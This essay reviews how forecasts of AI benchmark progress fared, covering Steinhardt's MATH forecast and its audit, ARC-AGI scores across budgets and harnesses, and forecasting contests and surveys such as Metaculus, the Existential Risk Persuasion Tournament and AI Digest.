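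**Using coverage as a measure of headroom.** The largest entry in the table came from Minerva's results with many samples. With 256 samples per problem, the 62-billion-parameter version had 84.5% coverage, while majority voting scored 43.4%. Lewkowycz and colleagues read some of the samples and found that correct answers often came from wrong reasoning. They estimated that the model's samples included a properly reasoned answer for at least 68% of problems.

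Steinhardt used the 68%, which left about 25 points between the vote and a perfect choice of answer. The strict upper bound for the smaller model was 84.5%, because MATH grades only the final answer, but a verifier that checks reasoning would be unlikely to select answers that were right by luck. For the largest model, he guessed that coverage with sound reasoning was around 80%. His central estimate assumed that better selection would recover about a third of the 25 points. Assuming only a partial recovery was sensible, since rare right answers are hard to identify.

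The group estimated that calculation mistakes made up about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors, or 15 points of the total score. Steinhardt thought these would be fairly easy to fix. He gave a 50% chance that somebody would connect a calculator to a model to fix them, if at least one industry laboratory published work on mathematics that year.

**Slowing the past trend.** Between March 2021 and June 2022, the best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, or 2.9 points a month by Steinhardt's count. Another year at that pace would have brought it to 85%. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. The agreement with the first method is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 60% was a judgement by people who had already considered how much Minerva could improve. The earlier pace also came from a single jump, so it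 is a poor guide to how fast a score rises in an ordinary month.

To estimate the chance of a year with no significant progress on MATH, Steinhardt counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a rate of λ per year, the chance of none in a year is e^−λ, which is 18% here. For major papers specifically on mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two chances gives 6%, but that assumes they are independent. He raised the estimate to 12% because a year with little work on language models would probably also bring little on mathematics, and because a new language model might come out without a MATH score.

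He had no formula for combining these results. He also considered that he had underestimated progress before, and then moved his forecast towards that of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions:

| Percentile | First version | After looking at Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | – | 55% |
| 12th | 55% | – |
| 33rd | 63% | 66% |
| 50th | 71% | 73% |
| 80th | 80% | 84% |
| 90th | 89% | 90% |

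The lowest row of each version reflects the chance of little or no progress. Above all, the first MATH forecasts lacked an explicit case like this alongside cases in which the record rises a lot.

### The result and the audit

The best eligible score on 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. OpenAI's "Let's Verify Step by Step" reached that score by fine-tuning GPT-4 and taking a vote among 1,860 samples per problem.

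Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, went back over his reasoning as well as his final number. He guessed that the gain broke down like this:

| Source of the gain | Estimated effect (points) | Had he listed it in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 | Partly |
| A larger model | +5 | Yes |
| A base model trained on enough text for its size | +4 | Yes |
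| More training text to go with the larger model | +2 | No |
| Less specialised mathematical training than Minerva had | −1 | No |

He credited himself with naming most of the sources and getting their sizes roughly right. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data too, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's model, for example, had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of specialised mathematics, while Minerva had trained on 26 billion. He had also expected better reasoning to come mainly from changes at test time, but the largest item in his breakdown came from training that OpenAI's researchers had done only to make the solutions easier to split into steps.

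The audit is a useful check on what he left out, but weaker evidence that he estimated the effect of each change correctly. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, and nobody had tested each change separately, so he was comparing one set of estimates with another. The entries add up to 18 points, but the score rose by 19.3. Voting over more samples might account for some of the difference. For Minerva, 64 samples had already captured 97% of the accuracy available from voting, so going to 1,860 would have added about a point and a half at most.

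MMLU was a second test of Steinhardt's calibration. His median was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of 72.5%, and the result again fell far outside their distribution. They could have seen from two existing models that their median was probably too low. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but on the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, Minerva scored 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. Using the better model for each group of subjects would add 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a score of 74.2%, which is already above Hypermind's median for the following year.

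Hypermind's forecasters did well on their second MATH forecast. After Minerva, they had raised their median for June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%, and Steinhardt thought their distribution was better than his because it was narrower and still contained the result. Metaculus had asked the public the same question in July 2022, in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), and the median was 74% when Steinhardt made his forecast. By the time forecasting closed a year later, Metaculus users had raised it to 76.3%, slightly further from the true result. They put half their probability between 70.7% and 79.5%, and the result fell just below that range.

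### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The table compares the original Hypermind forecasts with those that Metaculus users made after Minerva:

| Date | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The last two entries are lower bounds because the record score can't decrease. As of October 2025, Metaculus had not resolved the question for June 2025. The 94.8% bound comes from another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which resolved on 1 January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had reached about 95% in September 2024.

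The contest's forecasters were therefore at least 38 points too low for 2024 and 42 points too low for 2025. Steinhardt had once found a score of 80% in 2028 hard to believe, and MATH scores passed that level more than three years early. Metaculus users did far better after seeing Minerva, but their forecast of 88% for 2025 was still too low. Their error was at least 0.9 in log-odds, about twice the original Hypermind error on MMLU.

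### Which results count

The contest rules allowed a model to write out its working and to train on anything except the test set. Its developer did not have to release it, but had to report the score in a paper or through an official channel. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases. Small differences in how he read the rules could have moved the 2023 result across much of his own distribution:

| System | Score | Approximate percentile in Steinhardt's forecast | Did it count for June 2023? |
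|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a majority vote | 69.6% | 41st | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a process verifier | 78.2% | 64th | No, because of its training data |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 84.3% | 80th | No, because it came too late |

The process verifier was the improvement over majority voting that Steinhardt had put at the top of his list. It added 8.6 points, close to his estimate of 8, but it contributed nothing to the official score because OpenAI had trained it on data that the rules did not allow.

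GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, which let it write and run programs. The result appeared in August 2023, too late for that year's question, but it started an argument about the next one. One of MATH's creators wrote that such scores should not count, since the contests behind the benchmark ban calculators and the students in the original comparison had worked without them. Many AIME problems become much easier when a program can try a thousand possible answers. Other commenters replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not ban calculators, and that a model might in principle learn to do the same calculations internally.

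In early 2022, a comment under Barnett's question ruled out calculators. But that July, Steinhardt, who would judge the contest's results, included a calculator among the ways to raise the score.

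## ARC-AGI, what budgets bought and what was predicted

ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, limits what contestants may spend and publishes the cost of a run beside its score. On MATH, by contrast, a score from 1,860 samples per problem counted the same as a score from one sample. For some gains, ARC Prize's records show how much came from a bigger budget, a different harness or a new model.

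### Puzzles, splits and spending limits

An ARC puzzle typically has three example pairs of input and output grids that share a hidden rule, and one or more test inputs to apply it to. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. In one puzzle, the input contains coloured objects and a rectangular frame with holes in it. The solver has to resize each object to fit the hole of the same shape, and output only the framed area with every hole filled. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) uses this puzzle to show how puzzles in the second version of the benchmark combine several rules, whereas many in the first version had only one, such as "objects fall down".

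A system may submit two answers for each test grid. It can generate thousands of candidates but then has to pick two, which is the same selection problem as on MATH with one extra guess.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 harder public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private puzzles and 100 private ones. Entries in the 2024 contest ran on the private puzzles for less than 12 hours, with one graphics processor and no internet connection. *ARC Prize 2024* puts the cost of that computing at about $10. A second leaderboard used the semi-private puzzles and let entrants spend up to $10,000 on commercial models. To catch systems tuned to the public puzzles, ARC Prize considered a score overfitted if the public and semi-private results differed by more than ten points. The test-time training entry from Akyürek's team was overfitted by that rule, scoring 62.8% on the public puzzles and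 47.5% on the semi-private ones.

Even the private puzzles leaked a little information, because each score gave a team slightly more evidence about which methods suited those particular puzzles. Four contests used the same 100 puzzles, and the organisers estimate that they gave contestants about 10,000 scores on them.

### ARC-AGI-1 before o3

The record score rose slowly, from 20% in 2020 to about 33% at the start of 2024. The leading programs searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-4o, asked directly for the output grid, got 5% of the semi-private puzzles right, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 18%.

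Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score to 43% without changing the model. He had it write about 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle, ran every program on the example pairs, kept those that reproduced the outputs, and had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures. The examples were an imperfect verifier, because a program can fit three examples and still get the test grid wrong. The 38-point gain combines the effects of at least three changes: writing programs instead of grids, checking the programs, and sampling many of them. ARC Prize reports that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so the sampling budget accounted for a good part of the gain.

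The 2024 contest produced similar scores for far less money. The ARChitects won with 53.5% on the private puzzles. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was ineligible to win because it kept its code secret. The best score was 53.6% on the leaderboard with a spending limit 1,000 times higher. ARC Prize took this as a sign that massive computation might not be needed. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two leaders used different methods on different puzzles, and neither result shows how much either method would have gained from a larger budget.

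*Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) explains how the ARChitects spent so little. A search program explores every possible answer from the model, abandoning a partial answer as soon as its probability falls below a threshold. For almost any running time, this found more right answers than random sampling did. To choose among the candidates, the program rotates, mirrors and recolours the puzzle, uses the model to calculate each candidate's probability in every version, and multiplies the probabilities. A wrong answer that is probable in one version is usually improbable in another. The published system scored 71.6% on the public evaluation puzzles, about 18 points above the team's contest score on the private puzzles, and cost about two cents per puzzle.

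Different entries also solved different puzzles. In 2020 the best entry solved 20% of the private set, but all the entries together solved 49%. By the end of 2024, ARC Prize could reach 81% by combining many cheap contest entries, about 25 points more than the best of them scored alone.

### The two o3 scores

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented results for a preview version of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its scores at two budgets:

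| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public score | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens used on the semi-private puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

On the semi-private puzzles, each sample took about 56,000 tokens at both budgets. The larger budget therefore paid for more attempts, not longer ones. ARC Prize puts the difference in compute at 172 times, or 7.4 doublings, which gives

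(87.5 − 75.7) / log₂(172) ≈ 1.6 points per doubling

The gain in log-odds is 0.11 per doubling, close to the 0.09 that o1 gained from majority voting on the AIME mathematics contest and about a quarter of what o1 gained from longer reasoning. On the public puzzles, the same increase in samples added 8.7 points instead of 11.8, but the total gain in log-odds was almost the same, at 0.80 against 0.81.

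Two points are too few to determine the shape of a curve. For another 172-fold increase, a straight line through the two semi-private scores predicts 99.3%, and a logistic curve predicts 94.0%. If the score had already levelled off at a hundred samples, as majority-vote scores often do, it would have stayed at 87.5%. A third measurement at 64 or 128 samples would have helped to tell these cases apart. The slope is also uncertain, since with only 100 puzzles each score has a standard error of three to four points.

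The model contributed more to the score than the budget did. Three months earlier, o1-preview had scored 18% with a single answer per puzzle, and drawing six samples instead of one probably explains at most a small part of the rise to o3's 75.7%. It is harder to say how much came from better general reasoning, because OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company has tested a version without that training.

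Prices are a poor measure of the budget because they can change after a run is finished. Chollet and colleagues put the same two runs at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. The lower figures in the table come from a later revision, when ARC Prize switched to the price list of a different OpenAI model, though the numbers of samples and tokens stayed the same.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. At its medium setting, the released o3 scored 53.0% on the semi-private puzzles, almost 23 points below the preview's cheaper run. Anyone who had expected the public release to match that run would have overestimated its score by the same amount. The sources do not show how much of the shortfall came from a different model, different training or fewer samples.

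### ARC-AGI-2 in fourteen months

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Each puzzle in its evaluation sets had been solved by at least two members of the public, and the designers tried to exclude any that a brute-force search could solve. Scores fell back to near zero. The table combines results from the 120 semi-private puzzles with one result from the private set, so small differences between rows mean little.

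| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's search around Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's search around existing models | 72.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |
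| July 2026 | Best score to date | 92.5% | – |

The 3.0% score in the first row is barely meaningful. Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as noise, and 3.0% of 120 puzzles is fewer than four.

NVARC's 24% came from better training on puzzles of this kind rather than from a large general model. The team started from the ARChitects' 2024 system, which had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, generated many artificial puzzles, and used test-time training on a 4-billion-parameter model. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a cost of 20 cents a puzzle.

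The next two rows, from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), do not isolate the effect of a harness. Poetiq, a company that builds search programs around other developers' models, scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 at about 14 times the cost, but it used a different model. The clearest single-model evidence on budget is the pair of Claude Opus 5 scores from July 2026. Going from the High setting to Max added two points, but the model was already close to 90%, so there was little left to gain.

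New models account for most of the rise, but part of it may reflect practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over, until the hidden test puzzles resemble something the model has seen. It cites a line of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is the benchmark's own colour code, but the prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours. The example shows that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data, but not how much they raised the model's score.

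*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by mvakde, goes further and attributes the gains mainly to training on artificial ARC puzzles, citing the single-digit ARC-AGI-2 scores of models without reasoning training. Those scores are equally consistent with the view that reasoning training improves reasoning. The post argues more soundly that a price per puzzle leaves out what the developer spent on training, which makes large models look cheaper than they are. mvakde's own small network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for a total of 67 cents, including training.

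### ARC-AGI-3 and three kinds of gain

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The score for each level depends on how few actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from a mid-ranked performer among the people who finished the level on their first try. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. The score squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. The official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so one that barely finished every level in time would score about 4%. A model can raise its score a lot by using fewer actions, even if it doesn't win any more games. Going from 2 times to 1.2 times the human number of actions raises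 a level's score from 25% to 69%.

At the launch, the best model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later got 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 got 30.2% later that month and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on 3 September, all on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize published the full set of scores and costs:

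| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra's 99.9% is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Switching to the new model in the Standard harness added 55 points, changing the harness at maximum effort added 36, and picking the best effort setting added about one. These shares might differ if the changes were made in another order, because a harness can help one model more than another.

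More spending did not raise the score here. In the Standard harness, the maximum effort setting scored highest and cost least. In the Provider Adapter harness, each step up in effort lowered the cost and barely changed the score. One likely reason for the lower cost is that a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. A forecaster who plotted these scores against cost would conclude that spending more makes Astra worse. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores typically flatten as thinking time grows. The Provider Adapter scores fit that pattern, but they had little room to rise.

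The harness effect did not carry over exactly from one model to the next. Similar harness changes had raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Adding those 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives a forecast of 88%, and adding the gain in log-odds gives 87%. At maximum effort, Astra scored about 11 points above both forecasts. The forecasts also apply a gain measured on the public games to the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize designed to be harder.

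### Who gets the credit for a search

Greenblatt designed a search, and GPT-4o wrote the programs. People disagree about whether the resulting 43% says anything about GPT-4o.

ARC Prize now holds that a score achieved with a harness built for the benchmark mostly reflects the designer's work. For ARC-AGI-3, it paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it run Python code over its record of past moves. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness does not transfer to unfamiliar games, and it keeps these results off its official leaderboard. As ARC Prize partly concedes, the 97.1% also supports the opposite view, that a harness can reveal ability the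 model already has. The model could read the grids and play the game, even though it scored 0.0% without the harness.

Scores from searches without a language model are better evidence of how much the search and the model each contribute, and the results differ between the two older benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-1, a contestant with the user name alijs scored 40% on the private puzzles with a pure search over hand-written operations. Greenblatt's 43% is hardly better, so a lot of his score came from searching and checking. On ARC-AGI-2, the pure search that had won the 2020 contest scored 1.6%, so the searches that reached 54% and 72.9% must have depended heavily on their language models. Johan Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the search that reached 72.9%.

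OpenAI objected to the Standard harness of July 2026 after finding that it discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so it argued that the test should let them keep it too. This finding casts some doubt on earlier diagnoses. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had listed, among the models' failings, that they could beat a level without learning the game, and a model that loses its reasoning after each move might well fail in that way. But the harness was not the whole problem, because Sol reached only 38.3% with its memory restored, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

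Chollet accepted part of the argument. According to The Decoder, he rejected harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but approved of general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that Astra's 99.9% relied on software that rival developers cannot use. That is a good reason not to rank Astra against Claude Opus 5 by that score, but a weaker reason to disregard the score when forecasting what Astra's own customers can do with the model.

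It is also hard to tell from outside where a model ends and a search begins. When o3 appeared, Chollet guessed that it was searching through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging them. If so, the same search gets full credit when a developer builds it into a product and none when an outsider builds it. ARC Prize expects developers to build the best ideas into their models. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3 and ended up inside o1. A high score from an outsider's harness is therefore a useful hint, when forecasting for a particular date, about what a later model may do unaided. Land's 72.9% and Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% came in the same month.

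### Predictions and results

ARC Prize's own statements are the best-documented predictions about the benchmark. Most concern what some approach could not do, and few carry a probability.

On 13 September 2024, ARC Prize estimated in its article on o1 that Greenblatt's method would need over 100 million programs per puzzle to reach its 85% target, and wrote, "Practicality alone rules out O(x^n) search for scaled up AI systems." The estimate implies a gain of 2.7 points for each doubling beyond 2,048 programs. Fourteen weeks later, o3 passed 85% with 1,024 samples, though each was far longer than a typical program. The estimate may have been right about GPT-4o, but it could not be used to predict when a system would reach 85%, because a new model changed how score rose with samples. ARC Prize also wrote that systems like o1 would "still struggle to crack problems that require synthesizing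 brand new reasoning on the fly". Chollet's comments in December read as a retraction, since he called o3 capable of adapting to tasks it had never encountered and said that all intuitions about AI would need updating.

*ARC Prize 2024* describes the benchmark as unbeaten on 5 December and calls the lack of a winner in the contest "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI presented o3's score of 87.5% fifteen days later. The paper's claim is defensible if a solution has to be open and cheap, as the contest rules required, since nobody won the grand prize in 2024 or 2025. But five months without a winner was very weak evidence about what a well-funded laboratory had already built in private.

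The o3 announcement contains Chollet's firmest claim about scaling: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He added that training a bigger version of the same design on more data was not enough. This has held up. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their language models by a factor of more than 10,000, while the ARC-AGI-1 record stayed near 34%. ARC Prize reported in 2026 that the newest models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on the benchmark. The claim covers only that kind of scaling. It did not rule out language models solving the puzzles, and the same announcement reported o3's success on them.

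The same article included a numerical forecast for ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had not yet released. Early data suggested that the new puzzles would be hard for o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which is consistent with the forecast. However, this was a different o3 at a medium setting, so the result does not test what the preview model would have done with 1,024 samples. The bound was also loose, since someone who had planned around a score of 25% would have been off by a factor of eight. The forecast also did not indicate that the record would pass 80% within fourteen months.

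For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers expected that AI systems would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could win. This proved wrong in September 2026, when Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize itself reported the failed prediction. Its explanation was that once a leading model understands a game, it generally needs about as few actions as a person, so the hard part is understanding the game.

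An outside commentator came closer on timing, half in jest. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* said that extending the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do" would have ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year. The score had risen 7.4 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, and another rise of that size would bring it only to 15%. Repeating the gain in log-odds instead gives 62%, almost exactly Astra's score in the Standard harness. The match is partly luck, because it rests on a single step between two models and the score is not a share of solved problems.

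A forecaster could also have looked at how long earlier versions of the benchmark lasted. Models took about five years to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and eleven months to come within half a point of that on ARC-AGI-2. Two cases are a small sample, but ARC-AGI-2 was the better guide to ARC-AGI-3 because reasoning models already existed when it appeared. Its timeline suggested that models would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2027. Astra passed 85% in the Provider Adapter harness less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, but no model had done so in the Standard harness by then. A forecasting question about when models would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore have had two defensible answers on 3 September if it didn't specify the harness.

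## What forecasting contests and surveys got right and wrong

Contests and surveys ask for a probability or a number for a stated date, which makes the answers easier to grade than most of ARC Prize's predictions. Besides Hypermind's 2021 contest, five exercises produced forecasts of AI benchmarks that somebody can now check:

| Exercise | Who forecast | When | How far ahead | AI results to check |
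|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | Website users, 25 to 100 per question | 2020–21 | 4 months to 2 years | 32 questions on benchmarks |
| Public bet offer | Two researchers | April 2022 | 4 or 8 years | Seven milestones |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 experts and superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Up to 3 years | Three benchmarks and an Olympiad gold |
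| AI Digest survey | 421 people, many early in AI careers | November 2024–January 2025 | 1 year | Five benchmarks |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | November 2025–May 2026 | 8 months to 5 years | A coding benchmark and a measure of task length |

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the 2022 tournament and runs the expert panel.

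### Scores above the forecasts

The 2022 tournament asked about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, climate change and AI. These are the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
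|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were unrelated and the forecasters well calibrated, all four results would occur together about once in 32,000 tries based on the superforecasters' predictions, and once in 500 based on the experts'. But the questions were related, as in the Hypermind contest, so this was closer to one large surprise than to four. A lack of news does little to excuse the MATH forecast, because most of the tournament came after Minerva's result. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

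The experts' higher probabilities may reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

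Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions that had resolved, most of them not about AI. The Institute explains that simple rules suit many of these questions, which concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, though, a forecast of no change from Minerva's score would have been at least 19 points too low by June 2023.

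Metaculus users had earlier made a similar error on benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Of the 32 benchmark questions, 15 ended in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, compared with the eight expected from a well-calibrated forecaster.

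Most of these misses were small, and the forecasts did poorly largely because their ranges were too narrow. For top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in January 2022, the median forecast was 86.9% and the result was 88.3%. The miss was only 1.4 points, but the forecast put half its probability between 86.5% and 87.6%. On several image benchmarks, forecasters seem to have moved their predictions towards the existing record as months passed without a new result, until a new paper beat it. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate two years ahead than within one year.

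Forecasters' tendency to guess too low may be specific to benchmark scores, because analyses that included other kinds of AI questions don't show it. *An examination of Metaculus’ resolved AI predictions* (2021) found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Metaculus reported in 2023 that its AI forecasts comfortably beat naive baselines.

### A bet on slow progress

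In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, might be only a few years away. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that at most one would occur before 2026. The milestones included scoring more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, scoring more than 90% on MATH without a calculator, and winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. One person took this bet for $500 a side. Another took a version that ran to 2030, risking $1,500 to win $500.

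Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, when the MATH record was below 70%, and Besiroglu conceded that December. By 2026 models had passed 90% on MATH and reached gold level at the Olympiad, so both men would probably have lost even if they had waited, provided the Olympiad result met the detailed terms.

Barnett explained that he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a hard benchmark. After Minerva's result, he downloaded the problems and found that many, about 80% by his later estimate, needed only routine methods. He also realised that the record before Minerva, set by GPT-2, gave little evidence of what larger models could do. On MMLU, he had thought that random guessing would score 20%, but it scores 25%.

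The terms of a bet are a poor guide to what the person offering it believes. Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a one-in-four chance of winning to break even.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest survey was much more accurate. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, asked for the best score on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Two were SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. These were the other three:

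- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting program, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution.
- Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

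| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | Difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark for which the forecast was too high. The forecast missed by 12.6 percentage points on OSWorld and 7.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but the two misses are about the same size in log-odds.

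Some of these comparisons are inexact. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two of the newest models, which might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from different tests. The 24% on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own figure for o3, while the result came from Epoch, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

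The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast also combines two poor ones. People who answered before the o3 announcement had a median forecast of roughly 11%, about 30 points too low. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. Epoch's reviewer also aimed too high, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%. Unlike Barnett, who went wrong by not looking at the problems, the reviewer had sorted them by difficulty. About three-quarters were at undergraduate or graduate level, so a score near 75% had seemed reasonable. But a problem's difficulty for people only loosely predicted whether a model could solve it, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

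About a third of respondents also gave 80% ranges. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, with a low of 70% for Cybench and a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That average is close to perfect calibration, but all the ranges for a given benchmark were tested against the same result, so this is a test on only five events.

### Why forecasts missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

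Of the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Others said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting score. Its materials listed the record as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, a result the organisers learned of only later. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% is a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, and the same gain from 45% gives 71%. So if respondents were forecasting a gain over the starting score, the correct figure would have removed nearly half of the 20-point miss.

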